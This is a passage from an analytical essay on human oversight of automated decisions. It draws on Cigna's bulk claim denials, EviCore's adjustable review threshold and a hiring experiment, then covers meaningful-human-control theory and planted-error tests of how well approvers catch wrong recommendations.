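Cigna's bulk denials show what happens when a firm changes the cost of refusing a claim. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team created the program, told ProPublica that for cheaper claims, an ordinary review had cost more than paying the bill. A nurse would screen the claim and a medical director would then review it, which former executives said could cost a few hundred dollars. The tests on Cigna's list also typically cost a few hundred dollars. If a review cost $300 and the test $350, an insurer would have to deny six of every seven claims it reviewed to break even.

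The program, PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"), removed most of that work. Former employees said that the doctors saw no patient records, and one former Cigna doctor said it took about ten seconds to deny 50 claims. One medical director denied about 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. That would take about 40 hours at the average of 1.2 seconds each, but more than 8,000 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work, at four minutes each. By comparison, ProPublica cites testimony from a court case involving another insurer, Aetna, that one medical director can rule on 10,000 cases a year, or about 12 minutes each in a 2,000-hour year.

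Aghion and Tirole's explanation for rubber-stamping fits the Cigna doctors poorly. The doctors did not weigh the value of reading a file against the effort, because the process did not show them the file. Cigna had in effect set E close to zero. Muney defended the design by saying that the program picked out claims Cigna had a right to deny, and that manual review would require hiring many more doctors. If the list was accurate, reading the files would have changed few outcomes.

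The published figures don't show how accurate Cigna's denials were. The company expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal, so even if every appeal succeeded, 95 per cent of the denials would stand, whether or not they were right. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it medically necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

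The denial volumes come from internal records that journalists obtained, and no court established them. Cigna disputed the reporting and pointed out that these reviews take place after treatment, so they determine who pays and do not prevent care. Many states require a doctor to review denials made on medical grounds. A former executive who helped conceive the program said that its creators had thought it might fall into a legal grey zone, but that the company's lawyers approved it.

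Two Cigna health plan members, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, have sued the company in a federal court in California. The Hospitalist reports that they accuse Cigna of breaking state rules requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review. Cigna called the lawsuit "highly questionable" and said that it uses the technology to check the coding of standard, low-cost procedures. A congressional committee and the US Department of Labor also opened inquiries into the program, and the department was still examining such practices in April 2024.

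### Targets and prepared wording

Cigna's doctors had access to patient files when they handled requests for advance approval, but the company influenced how long they spent reading them. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes the experience of Debby Day, who reviewed cases that nurses had marked for denial or were unsure about. The arrangement was the same as with an AI recommender, in that someone else prepared a recommendation and a doctor had to make the final decision. Because the recommendations came from nurses, the case is not evidence about trust in AI.

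Day found mistakes by reading the files. One nurse had entered a mother's name instead of her newborn baby's in a request for an epilepsy evaluation. Another recommended refusing a neck ultrasound when the patient had injured a hip.

Reading took time, and Cigna gave more than 70 of its doctors a monthly spreadsheet on which they could compare their output. Rucker and Armstrong worked out a formula that reproduced 87 per cent of the scores exactly and nearly all of the others to within two percentage points:

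score = (number of cases × time allotted per case) / hours worked

In October 2020 Cigna put Day on an improvement plan that required a score of at least 70 per cent, and warned her that she could lose her job. For a doctor who handled only four-minute cases, a score of 70 per cent allows about five minutes and 43 seconds per case, including any time between cases. The formula does not account for whether a decision was right. Day said that she and others had asked how often patients won appeals against the doctors' decisions, and that nobody would tell them.

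Cigna disputed much of this account. It said the handling times were averages, not limits, the spreadsheet was mainly for planning staff numbers, and the journalists' copy was inaccurate. It denied that doctors' pay depended on handling times or denials. But in a 2019 email, Day's manager had written that the number of transactions was one factor in raises, bonuses and stock awards. The emails and the improvement plan are better evidence of pressure on Day than of how her colleagues worked. For evidence about her colleagues, the article relies mostly on former employees, two of whom described a habit known inside the company as "click and close".

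Cigna argued that a doctor in a hurry would approve everything, since a denial involves a closer look at the clinical data and a letter. Day and another former medical director said that denying was faster because the doctor could paste in wording the nurse had already supplied. Whichever account is right, the speed of each answer depended largely on how Cigna had organised the work. A firm can make agreement with a recommendation the default by preparing the text for it and leaving a doctor who disagrees to write an explanation from scratch.

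Approvers may also worry about blame. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the EDPS, the EU's data protection supervisor, observes that people may not override a system because they fear the consequences if its recommendation later proves correct. They therefore face a penalty for mistaken refusals but no equivalent one for mistaken approvals. A doctor in this position might read the whole file, suspect an error and still approve the recommendation. Approvers may also feel unqualified to challenge a system that works with specialised data.

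### Choosing which cases a doctor sees

A firm can change the number of denials without hurrying its doctors. EviCore, which Cigna owns, reviews requests for advance approval for more than 100 insurers. According to ProPublica, its algorithm estimates the chance that a request would win approval. The algorithm can approve requests itself, but it sends doubtful ones to nurses and doctors, and only a doctor can issue the final denial.

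Five former employees said that EviCore could move the threshold, which some insiders called "the dial". If it sent its staff every request with an estimated chance below 95 per cent, they would review and deny more requests than if it sent only those below 75 per cent. Several former employees said that the company had adjusted the threshold to show clients bigger savings, sometimes without telling them. Under some contracts, EviCore took over the cost of a type of care and kept some or all of the savings.

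Cigna, answering for EviCore, said the company used algorithms only to speed up approvals, and that the teams that build them and deal with clients work separately from the reviewers. Even if both statements were true, total denials would still rise when somebody moved the threshold, as they did at the invented insurer. The doctors also worked quickly; one former EviCore doctor said her supervisor required at least 15 decisions an hour.

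Even a count of denials would miss part of the effect. In Vermont, where the state's Medicaid programme for people on low incomes used EviCore, requests for heart scans fell by 38 per cent in little more than a year. An EviCore executive has called this kind of decline the "sentinel effect" and said that doctors who know about the reviews make fewer inappropriate requests. Doctors said that the difficulty of fighting such companies also discourages legitimate requests. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often a boss overrules subordinates as one sign of who has real authority, but warn that subordinates may never propose what they expect the boss to reject.

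### Professionals overseeing a biased system

These cases show how firms can discourage approvers from disagreeing. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, found that even frequent disagreement may not give approvers effective power over the decision. In the experiment, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose whom to hire or lend to.

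The applicants were real people whose performance the researchers had already measured. As Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues explain in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 528 members of the public had each spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers. They had also received a loan of 100 points, which tripled in value, and decided how much to pay back. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI model. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. The "fair" models left both out.

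Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third worked without AI, a third saw a fair model's recommendations and a third saw a generic model's. The researchers told those with AI which model they had, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals' pay depended on how many sums a chosen applicant had done or how much of the loan the applicant repaid.

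| | Without AI | With the fair model | With the generic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring: sums by the applicants chosen | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Hiring: sums by the applicants recommended | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |
| Lending: points repaid by the applicants chosen | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Lending: points repaid by the applicants recommended | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |

Without AI, the professionals did no better than chance. Most would have earned more by always following either kind of model, yet even when the recommendation was at its strongest, they chose the recommended applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random picks. Aghion and Tirole's uninformed boss would do the opposite. Gaudeul and colleagues see the professionals' behaviour as *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice in favour of one's own judgement. Douer and Meyer's student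 inspectors similarly relied too much on their own weak judgement when they had a good classifier.

But the generic model's bias still affected who was chosen. Professionals working alone tended to favour women. Those using the fair model did not, and those using the generic model were biased against women, though in the more detailed analysis this bias appeared mainly among male professionals. The generic model also made professionals less likely to choose Italians. Despite the warning, they followed the generic model as often as the fair one and rated it no less fair.

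People can overrule a system almost half the time and it can still bias the results, because its errors all favour the same group. Suppose a model recommends the man in each of 100 pairs of equally good applicants, one man and one woman, and professionals follow it 55 times. Men then get 55 of the jobs and women 45, even though the professionals overrode the model 45 per cent of the time. To correct the bias, they would have had to disagree with the model more often when it favoured a man because of his sex.

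German professionals who used the fair model were still biased against Italian applicants. Professionals who had stated a stronger preference for a certain kind of applicant beforehand were more likely to choose one, and this link was about as strong with either model as without AI. Being able to override the fair model therefore let some professionals discriminate when the model did not.

The setting limits what the results imply for real hiring. The professionals earned only a few euros and could not interview anyone or look for information that the model lacked. With a full application to read, they might have had better reasons to disagree. Their own accounts revealed little about their choices, since those who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it.

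The evidence on company interests comes from follow-up interviews with 13 of the participants. They saw their role as representing their employer's point of view and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. When fairness and the company's interests conflicted, they tended to put the company first. The EU Policy Lab, which ran the study, reported in a news summary that professionals "often prioritised company interests over fairness", which is a broad conclusion to draw from 13 volunteers.

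The payment scheme in the main experiment created a similar conflict by rewarding professionals for picking applicants who performed well without penalising them for discriminating. The generic models' picks performed better on average than the fair models' picks, so professionals who cared only about their pay had good reason to follow the discriminatory advice. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, congruence was high because the payments left fairness out of B, and more time to read would not change that. The interviewees asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, but at most firms that guidance would have to come from the employer whose interests they were already putting first.

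## Control as responsiveness to human reasons

The entropy measure gives the same score to a doctor who reverses the hypothetical insurer's 60 wrong denials and to one who reverses 60 of the 300 at random, even though the two doctors differ in which patients are refused.

| | Refusals sent when the policy covers the treatment | Refusals sent when it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Careful doctor | 0 of 60 | 240 of 240 |
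| Doctor who draws lots | about 48 of 60 (80%) | about 192 of 240 (80%) |
| Doctor who signs everything | 60 of 60 | 240 of 240 |

On one influential philosophical account, control depends on responsiveness to reasons. The careful doctor's decisions are responsive in this way because they change with the policy and the file. When the doctor draws lots instead, a claim flagged by the system has an 80 per cent chance of refusal, whatever the policy covers.

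### Guidance control and Nozick's conditions

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza worked out the account for ordinary human action in 1998. They hold that people are morally responsible for an action only if they have *guidance control* over it. This requires the mechanism, or process of deciding, that led to the action to be moderately responsive to reasons. Across a fair range of circumstances, it must enable the person to recognise strong reasons for acting differently and to act on them. The mechanism fails this condition if, for example, someone with agoraphobia sees a person in the street who needs help and agrees that they ought to go out, but is unable to leave the house.

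The mechanism must also be the person's own. People make it their own by recognising, on good evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for the effects. Someone acting under brainwashing fails this condition, even if they respond sensibly to the situation.

The doctor who draws lots meets only the ownership condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) that a person who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin. The doctor is therefore answerable for using lots, even though nothing in a patient's file can affect the draw.

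Fischer and Ravizza consider alternative circumstances only to find out what the actual mechanism is like, so the person need not be able to bring them about. This helps explain the case of the careful doctor who scores 0 on the entropy measure because the system is faultless. The doctor would have refused to sign if a file had shown that the policy covered the treatment, so the doctor's mechanism responds to reasons even though it never changes an outcome.

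To make this responsiveness more exact, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Nozick held that a person knows that P when four conditions are met:

1. P is true.
2. The person believes that P.
3. If P were not true, the person would not believe it.
4. If P were true, the person would believe it.

Suppose rain stops play in a Wimbledon final between Federer and Nadal, and the broadcaster shows last year's final between the same players. A viewer sees Federer win and concludes that he is this year's champion. Federer does go on to win, so the belief is true, and the viewer had good grounds for it. But the viewer would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost, so the belief fails condition 3. Similarly, a doctor who opens the wrong patient's file, finds good grounds for refusal and signs may issue a correct denial by luck.

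A good record therefore doesn't prove tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow, because most of its wolf photographs had snow in them. It did well until someone showed it a husky in the snow. Even the careful doctor's perfect record could have a similar explanation. If all 60 wrong denials came from one hospital, a doctor who always sided with that hospital would have the same record without considering the policy.

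### From one mind to an arrangement of people and machines

Campaigners and diplomats took up the phrase *meaningful human control* in debates about autonomous weapons, without agreeing on what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use guidance control to define it. Their argument can be set out in five steps:

1. People are morally responsible for an action only if the mechanism behind it responds to reasons and is their own.
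2. The mechanism behind an action can extend beyond one person's head. When people act through an autonomous system, the mechanism includes the system, its operators and its interface.
3. For people to be responsible for what the system does, this larger mechanism must respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the relevant facts. This is the *tracking* condition.
4. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. This is the *tracing* condition.
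5. Meaningful human control is the kind of control that makes people responsible, so it requires both tracking and tracing.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adopt step 1 as a promising starting point without defending it in full. Philosophers who think that responsibility requires a will free of outside causes would ask for more. Step 2 matters more for a sign-off. When one person decides alone, the reasons that guide the decision and the understanding behind it normally both belong to that person. At an insurer, the decisions may follow the finance department's reasons, while only an engineer at the supplier understands the system. Most of the difficulties with the theory come from this separation of reasons and understanding.

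The word "tracing" comes from cases such as drunk driving, in which responsibility for a crash traces back to the earlier choice to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to other people's earlier choices. A pilot, for example, should check before take-off that the aircraft's systems will make it possible to avoid a collision. If someone else's poor design or maintenance prevents this check, responsibility may trace back to that person. They add that designers must not make such checks unduly difficult. A firm makes checks harder when it doesn't tell its approvers the results of appeals, as Debby Day said happened at Cigna.

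### Cost and need at the insurer

Changing one fact at a time can show which reasons the insurer's system tracks. Suppose a tester takes 100 claims that the system recommends paying and raises only the price of the treatment, from $300 to $3,000. The system now recommends denying 40 of them. The tester then takes 100 claims that the system recommends denying and adds a test result showing that the patient needs the treatment. The system changes its recommendation for only two. It is tracking cost, which is the firm's reason, much more closely than the patient's need, which is the doctor's.

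But tracking applies to the whole arrangement, including the doctor. If the doctor reads every file and refuses to sign denials of needed treatment, the denials that go out will track need even though the software barely does. If the insurer then triples the caseload and the doctor stops reading the files, the arrangement will no longer track need, although nobody has changed the software or the doctor's formal powers.

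Under the tracing condition, responsibility may lie with someone other than the doctor. The official who chose the threshold has seen estimates of how many more claims the insurer will deny, and knows that patients may object. The doctor sees one file at a time and may not know that price affects the recommendation. In a well-known philosophical example, a captain orders Jim to choose one prisoner to be shot, and will have all of them shot if Jim refuses. The philosopher Frances Kamm traces responsibility for the death to the captain, who set up the choice. A doctor with an impossible caseload is in a milder version of Jim's position. Responsibility traces to whoever set the caseload, but the doctor may keep some of it because, unlike Jim, doctors can usually complain or resign.

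Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also point out that a firm can improve tracking by simplifying the system's surroundings. A self-driving car that handles cyclists badly may still be under meaningful control on a road closed to cyclists. Similarly, the insurer could automatically pay all claims for cancer treatment if those were the claims where the system most often missed a patient's need.

### Whose reasons count

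The tracking condition requires only that the relevant reasons belong to human beings. These may be designers, lawmakers or policymakers, even when the system does not always follow its operator's reasons. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, also allow that a company, a society or a state can have meaningful control. On this view, an insurer may control its denials even if none of its doctors does.

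A system can also be under meaningful control while serving bad ends. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that an autonomous weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. They hold that the weapon meets both conditions, because it responds to the commander's aims and the commander understands what it will do. Similarly, if executives knowingly set a system to deny covered treatment because few patients appeal, the denials are under their control. This seems right, since it would be odd if bad motives made them less answerable. A law requiring only meaningful human control would therefore not protect the patients.

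The commander's case fits awkwardly with the requirement that a system respond to the *relevant moral* reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people who disagree about which norms a system should follow may also disagree about whether it satisfies the tracking condition. An insurer could argue that cost is a moral reason too, because unnecessary treatment raises everyone's premiums.

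In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) argues that the theory conflates two kinds of reason. A *motivating* reason is the consideration a person acts on, and a *normative* reason is a fact that actually counts in favour of acting. Someone who takes an umbrella because they wrongly believe it will rain has a motivating reason but no normative one. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe tracking in terms of people's intentions and plans, which are close to motivating reasons. But a drug addict also acts on motivating reasons, and lacks control because the good reasons for stopping have no effect. Veluwenkamp concludes that a theory built on guidance control must require systems to track normative reasons. If a faulty summary convinces a doctor that a covered treatment is experimental, the system should respond to what the policy covers rather than to the doctor's mistaken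 belief.

This correction makes it harder to tell who is in control. Suppose a retired medical director thinks the insurer should pay for every covered treatment, and the careful doctor's decisions happen to agree. If tracking concerned the director's beliefs, the director would clearly not be in control, because a change of mind would not affect any claim. But if tracking concerns normative reasons, the relevant reason is that the policy covers the treatment. The doctor's decisions vary with that fact, which is as much a reason for the director to favour payment as it is for the doctor.

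Philosophers call a reason *agent-neutral* if it is a reason for anyone. Utilitarians, for example, think that everyone has the same moral reason to increase happiness. A reason is *agent-relative* if it depends on who the person is, as when someone visits a patient in hospital because the patient is their mother. Veluwenkamp argues that the theory should identify who is responsible when a system causes harm, and that its supporters give tracking an important role in doing this. But if all reasons are agent-neutral, tracking cannot do it, since no set of reasons belongs to the operator and not to the designer. Veluwenkamp concludes that the theory is incompatible with views, including many forms of consequentialism, on which all reasons are agent-neutral.

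Veluwenkamp describes three possible solutions. Supporters could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, which would commit them to one side of a large dispute in ethics. They could return to motivating reasons and give up the theory's support from work on individual responsibility. Or they could leave responsibility to the tracing condition alone, which Veluwenkamp prefers. This last option also explains why the commander, who understands the weapon, is answerable for the attack whether or not there was any good reason for it. But tracking then becomes a test of whether a system behaves well, and no longer helps to show which person controls it.

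In another reply, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that people acquire reasons through their roles. A supervisor has a reason to make time for their own students that a stranger does not have, even if mentoring is good for everyone. A system that tracks these reasons can then be tied to a particular person. Baum and colleagues accept that this limits the theory to cases where someone occupies such a role.

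Control as responsiveness to human reasons is harder to apply when the approver has conflicting roles. An insurer's doctor has a reason as a physician to put the patient's need first and a reason as an employee to follow the firm's policy. Baum and colleagues want the person who delegates a task to settle such conflicts explicitly in advance. Here the insurer delegates the task, so the doctor's professional reasons would count only as far as the insurer chose to include them.

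### Distant reasons and the power to intervene

A single action can have many reasons. A driver may steer right to leave the motorway, so that they can get home and sleep well before work. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio place such reasons on a scale by how closely they bear on what a system does. *Proximal* reasons, such as the intention to brake now, are simple and usually close to the action in time. *Distal* reasons, such as a plan to get home safely or a society's traffic norms, are more general and affect behaviour through the proximal ones. Drivers typically supply proximal reasons, and governments supply distal ones through laws.

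They apply the scale to a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a lorry crossing the road. The car would have stopped if the driver had braked in time, so it responded to his proximal reasons. But he also intended to arrive safely, and the car was not designed to detect that he could not ensure this himself. It could have slowed down and stopped at the side of the road when he failed to respond to its warnings.

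An insurer's software can have the same defect. It stops a denial when a doctor rejects it, but does nothing when a doctor signs 50 denials in ten seconds, even though the doctor presumably doesn't want to deny covered treatment. Software designed to respond to that more distant reason could hold the denial letters until someone had checked a sample.

The scale also raises the question of whether a person can control a system without being able to intervene. Train passengers plan to reach a certain place by a certain time, and the train carries out their plan although they cannot affect its route or speed. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use the example to show that people often have distal reasons without the detailed intentions needed to act on them. The passengers can hardly be said to control the train, because it would still go to the same station if they all changed their minds halfway.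 The timetable planners have a better claim to control, even if they never touch the controls, because the train would run differently if their reasons changed.

On this theory, a person can control a system despite a delay between the person's decision and its effect. A rover on Mars can respond to a driver on Earth after a delay of about 14 minutes. An official who sets a threshold in January can control denials in June, provided that the official's reasons still affect the system. But an approver who wants patients to get the treatment they need, and works in an arrangement that provides it, may have no control if the arrangement would stay the same whatever the approver wanted.

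In an individual case, though, people usually expect control to include some power to act. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues build this expectation into four properties that designers can aim for in *Meaningful human control* (2022). The table applies these properties to the insurer.

| Property | What it could mean at the insurer |
|---|---|
| The system has an explicit range of situations in which it can and morally ought to operate, and it stays within that range | Staff define which claims the system may assess and keep it away from the others |
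| People and the AI system have compatible representations of the task and of each other's limits | "Medically necessary" means the same thing in the software as it does to the doctor |
| People have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility | A doctor who answers for denials has the file, time to read it and the power to refuse |
| Explicit links connect the system's actions to people who know that they are responsible | Records link each denial to the official who set the threshold as well as to the doctor |

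Under the third property, people should have authority only over what they are able to do, and responsibility only for what they have authority over. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues illustrate the danger of a mismatch with a hiring system that scores recorded video interviews. The employer sets the pass mark, and nobody receives an explanation of the scores. A manager may have the final say over whom to hire, but has little ability to use that authority if they merely sign off on the recommendations. Under the original theory, a system could track the firm's reasons while the only person who met the tracing condition was a well-informed but powerless doctor. The third property is meant to fix that weakness.

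Some failures appear only across many decisions. Baum and colleagues describe an AI secretary that declines meetings for the head of a research group. Each refusal has a reasonable explanation, such as a full diary, but over a week most of the refusals are to students, who tend to ask at short notice. The head cares about mentoring and would object to this pattern, but cannot see it in any single refusal. A doctor who approves denials one at a time has the same problem. Baum and colleagues recommend advance control, in which a person specifies the system's purposes, its limits, the values it must respect and the conditions for calling in a human. The person then inspects the results and revises the instructions. They warn that written instructions achieve nothing unless some mechanism makes the system respond to them.

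### Understanding spread over several people

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require one person to understand both what a system can do and their own responsibility for its use. They describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The tracing condition fails because the necessary knowledge is divided between the two groups and no single person is in a position to act on all of it.

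The same could happen at the insurer if the supplier's engineers knew that one recommended denial in five was wrong, while the doctor thought almost all were right. A single email correcting the doctor might satisfy the tracing condition, but it would not give the doctor time to read the files. This is one reason tracing alone is a weak test of an approver's control.

Understanding a complicated system well enough to control it may be too much to ask of one person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a list by the former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon of what a general would have to assess before using an autonomous weapon, including its accuracy, its ability to comply with the law on that battlefield, whether staff could switch it off immediately and whether the enemy could tamper with it. They respond that commanders need better training. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also allow a group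 of people to hold the necessary understanding between them. That seems reasonable for a committee that meets, shares what it knows and can stop the system, but too generous for an engineer and a doctor who have never spoken.

The condition can also be too easy to meet. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) interprets the theory as satisfied when both conditions hold for some of the many people involved. One well-informed chief medical officer could then satisfy the theory for the whole insurer, however little its approvers understood. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call the conditions necessary but do not claim they are sufficient.

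*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) describes an earlier method for automated driving that estimates how far each person involved can exert meaningful control and produces a score for the system. An insurer would learn more from the separate estimates than from the overall score, because the estimates could show that the official who sets the threshold is well placed to exercise control and the doctor is not.

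### Attempts to measure it

Most attempts to make the theory measurable concern cars. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) scores each path a vehicle could take by how well it fits the reasons of everyone affected:

S = B(w) × the sum, over all people i, of wᵢ × (the sum, over that person's reasons b, of αᵢᵦ × Fᵢᵦ)

Here F is how well the path satisfies a reason, α is how much that reason matters to the person, and w is the weight given to the person. B is a penalty for unbalanced weights, intended to stop designers from ignoring anyone.

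Suppose the insurer used the formula with one reason each for the firm and the patient. Denying a claim satisfies the firm's reason to degree 0.9 and the patient's to degree 0.1, while paying satisfies them to degrees 0.2 and 0.9. If the firm has a weight of 0.8 and the patient 0.2, denial scores 0.74 and payment 0.34 before the penalty. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, denial scores 0.42 and payment 0.62. Whoever sets the weights therefore has much of the control. The penalty can show that one set of weights is less balanced than another, but it cannot reverse a decision once someone has fixed the weights, because B depends only on the weights and so multiplies both scores by the same amount.

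Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-Drive*, test tracking by experiment. They gave AI models that process images and text a scene of a car stuck behind a cyclist, on a road where overtaking is illegal but the opposite lane may be clear. In earlier research, most experts had recommended overtaking when the lane was clear. The researchers compared the models' decisions with and without a list of 13 kinds of human reason, including safety, legality, comfort and fairness. They then varied facts such as how close an oncoming vehicle was and how long the car had been waiting. They looked for changes in the decisions because a model's explanation may be a rationalisation that did not influence its choice.

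Adding the reasons moved decisions towards the experts' recommendation, but the model responded more to some changes in the scene than to others. The agreement with experts comes partly from the method, because the researchers first selected the model and prompt that matched the experts most often. They also supplied all 13 reasons together, so the comparison cannot show which ones made the difference. The models came from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, which newer models had already overtaken, so the procedure is more useful than the results. An insurer could use the procedure to test whether its system responds to price or to need.

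Asking people whether they feel in control is easier, but their answers can mislead. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, put 24 drivers in a simulator with partly automated steering. In every automated trial, the car failed to detect a motorcyclist and, without warning, steered towards a collision that the driver had to intervene to prevent. In some trials, the driver and the automation steered together through forces on the wheel, while in others the automation stopped steering when the driver took over. After each trial, drivers rated statements based on the four properties, such as whether they had sufficient control and whether the car understood their intentions.

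As the researchers predicted, drivers felt less understood when they and the automation pushed the wheel in opposite directions. The researchers also expected drivers who noticed or corrected the car's mistake sooner to feel more in control, but those who took longer tended to rate their control higher. All the drivers were from the student and research community at one Dutch university, and George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary. Even so, the results give firms a reason to be cautious about surveys in which their approvers report feeling in control.

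## What an approver must know and be able to do

An approver may be able to stop a wrong decision but rarely need to. A firm can't judge that ability from the number of refusals or from how much control the approver feels they have. It has to look at what the approver knows, what happens when they refuse, and how they perform when there is an error to catch.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

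Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person is effective at this only if they meet four conditions:

- *Causal power*: the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- *Epistemic access*: the person knows enough about the situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it.
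- *Self-control*: the person can choose any of the available actions and carry it out.
- *Fitting intentions*: the person wants to reduce the risk, while giving suitable weight to other people's interests.

In each row of the table, the fictional insurer's system wrongly recommends denying a heart scan, and the doctor meets all but one of the four conditions.

| Missing condition | What happens |
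|---|---|
| Causal power | The doctor spots the mistake and refuses to sign, but the insurer passes every refused denial to a colleague who signs without reading. The doctor knows this and cannot prevent it |
| Epistemic access | The doctor is alert, means well and could stop the letter, but sees only a summary that leaves out the test result showing why the patient needs the scan |
| Self-control | The doctor spots the mistake and means to refuse, but after a double shift and 200 approvals in a row, clicks "approve" out of habit |
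| Fitting intentions | The doctor spots the mistake and could easily refuse, but signs to keep up a good score for speed |

In practice, the conditions often fail together. Sterz and colleagues describe a person overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. The overseer loses self-control in the relevant sense, and soon loses track of what the vehicles are doing.

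Sterz and colleagues distinguish options that only seem to work, such as a broken stop button, from real but unattractive options, such as halting a production line. On this view, a doctor who would lose a bonus by refusing still has causal power, and the bonus puts only their intentions at risk. It is slightly odd to locate the problem in the doctor's intentions when those would be fine under different terms of employment. The firm set the terms, so it makes more sense to change them than to look for doctors who would refuse even if they lost the bonus.

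Sterz and colleagues define moral responsibility as meeting the first three conditions, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. The doctor chasing a speed score is therefore responsible for the wrong denial, while the other three are not, at least when they handle the claim. The insurer's managers may also be responsible, because several people can meet the conditions for the same risk. People's own feelings seem to follow a similar pattern. In an experiment described in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants with no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a drone crash than participants with a meaningful choice.

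All four conditions can be met to different degrees, and Sterz and colleagues do not specify how much of each is enough. Some measures also have mixed effects. For example, making approvers justify their decisions may encourage them to read more carefully, but if only overrides need a report, it may also discourage them from overriding the system.

The way a firm organises the work can weaken several conditions at once. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave four groups of experts in psychology or computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. The experts often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They had a better experience when they learned where the system tended to go wrong and looked there, or when they concentrated on borderline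 answers. The workshops were small and examined how the work felt, so they don't show which approach catches the most errors.

### Testing the ability with planted errors

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection problem, in which an overseer gathers clues until they justify stepping in. A firm can measure how well someone does this by planting errors for which it already knows the correct answers.

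Suppose the invented insurer takes 50 claims that its policy clearly covers, marks them as recommended denials and mixes them into a doctor's ordinary queue over several weeks. It holds back the letters for these claims so that no patient suffers if the doctor misses one. The doctor catches 15 of the 50, a detection rate of 30 per cent.

Fifty claims are a small sample, so the doctor's true rate could be noticeably higher or lower. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range:

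(k + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± z / (n + z²) × √(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)

Here k is the number of errors caught, n is the number planted, and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. With 15 errors caught out of 50, the interval is 0.314 ± 0.123, or roughly 19 to 44 per cent. If the insurer repeated the test many times, about 95 per cent of the intervals it calculated would contain the true rate. If the insurer planted 200 errors and the doctor caught 60, the interval would narrow to between 24 and 37 per cent.

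At a detection rate of 30 per cent, the doctor would stop about 18 of the 60 wrong denials in the insurer's usual batch of 300 and sign the other 42.

The insurer also needs to count false alarms, since a doctor who refused everything would catch all 50 planted errors. Suppose the doctor refused ten (5 per cent) of 200 denials that the insurer knows to be correct. The doctor is then telling correct denials from wrong ones, with a sensitivity of about 1.1 on the scale Douer and Meyer used for their student inspectors. If the doctor had refused 60 of the 200 (30 per cent), the sensitivity would be zero, because the doctor would be refusing correct and wrong denials at the same rate.

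Several details affect what the test measures:

- The planted errors have to resemble real ones. A doctor may notice the wrong patient's name every time and still miss a misread policy clause.
- The errors should be spread thinly, because a doctor who suddenly meets many mistakes will probably start reading more carefully.
- The insurer should check that each refusal would actually have stopped the letter, which tests causal power.
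- A second round with complete files and no time limit can show what is holding the doctor back. If the doctor then catches 40 out of 50, the main problem is the working conditions and not a lack of skill.

Fitting intentions are harder to test because a doctor who suspects a test may behave better than usual. An insurer might welcome the better behavior, provided it keeps planting errors. Sterz and colleagues also recommend exposing overseers to system errors as training, so a doctor who has taken the test may later do better than colleagues who haven't.

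### What an override rate leaves out

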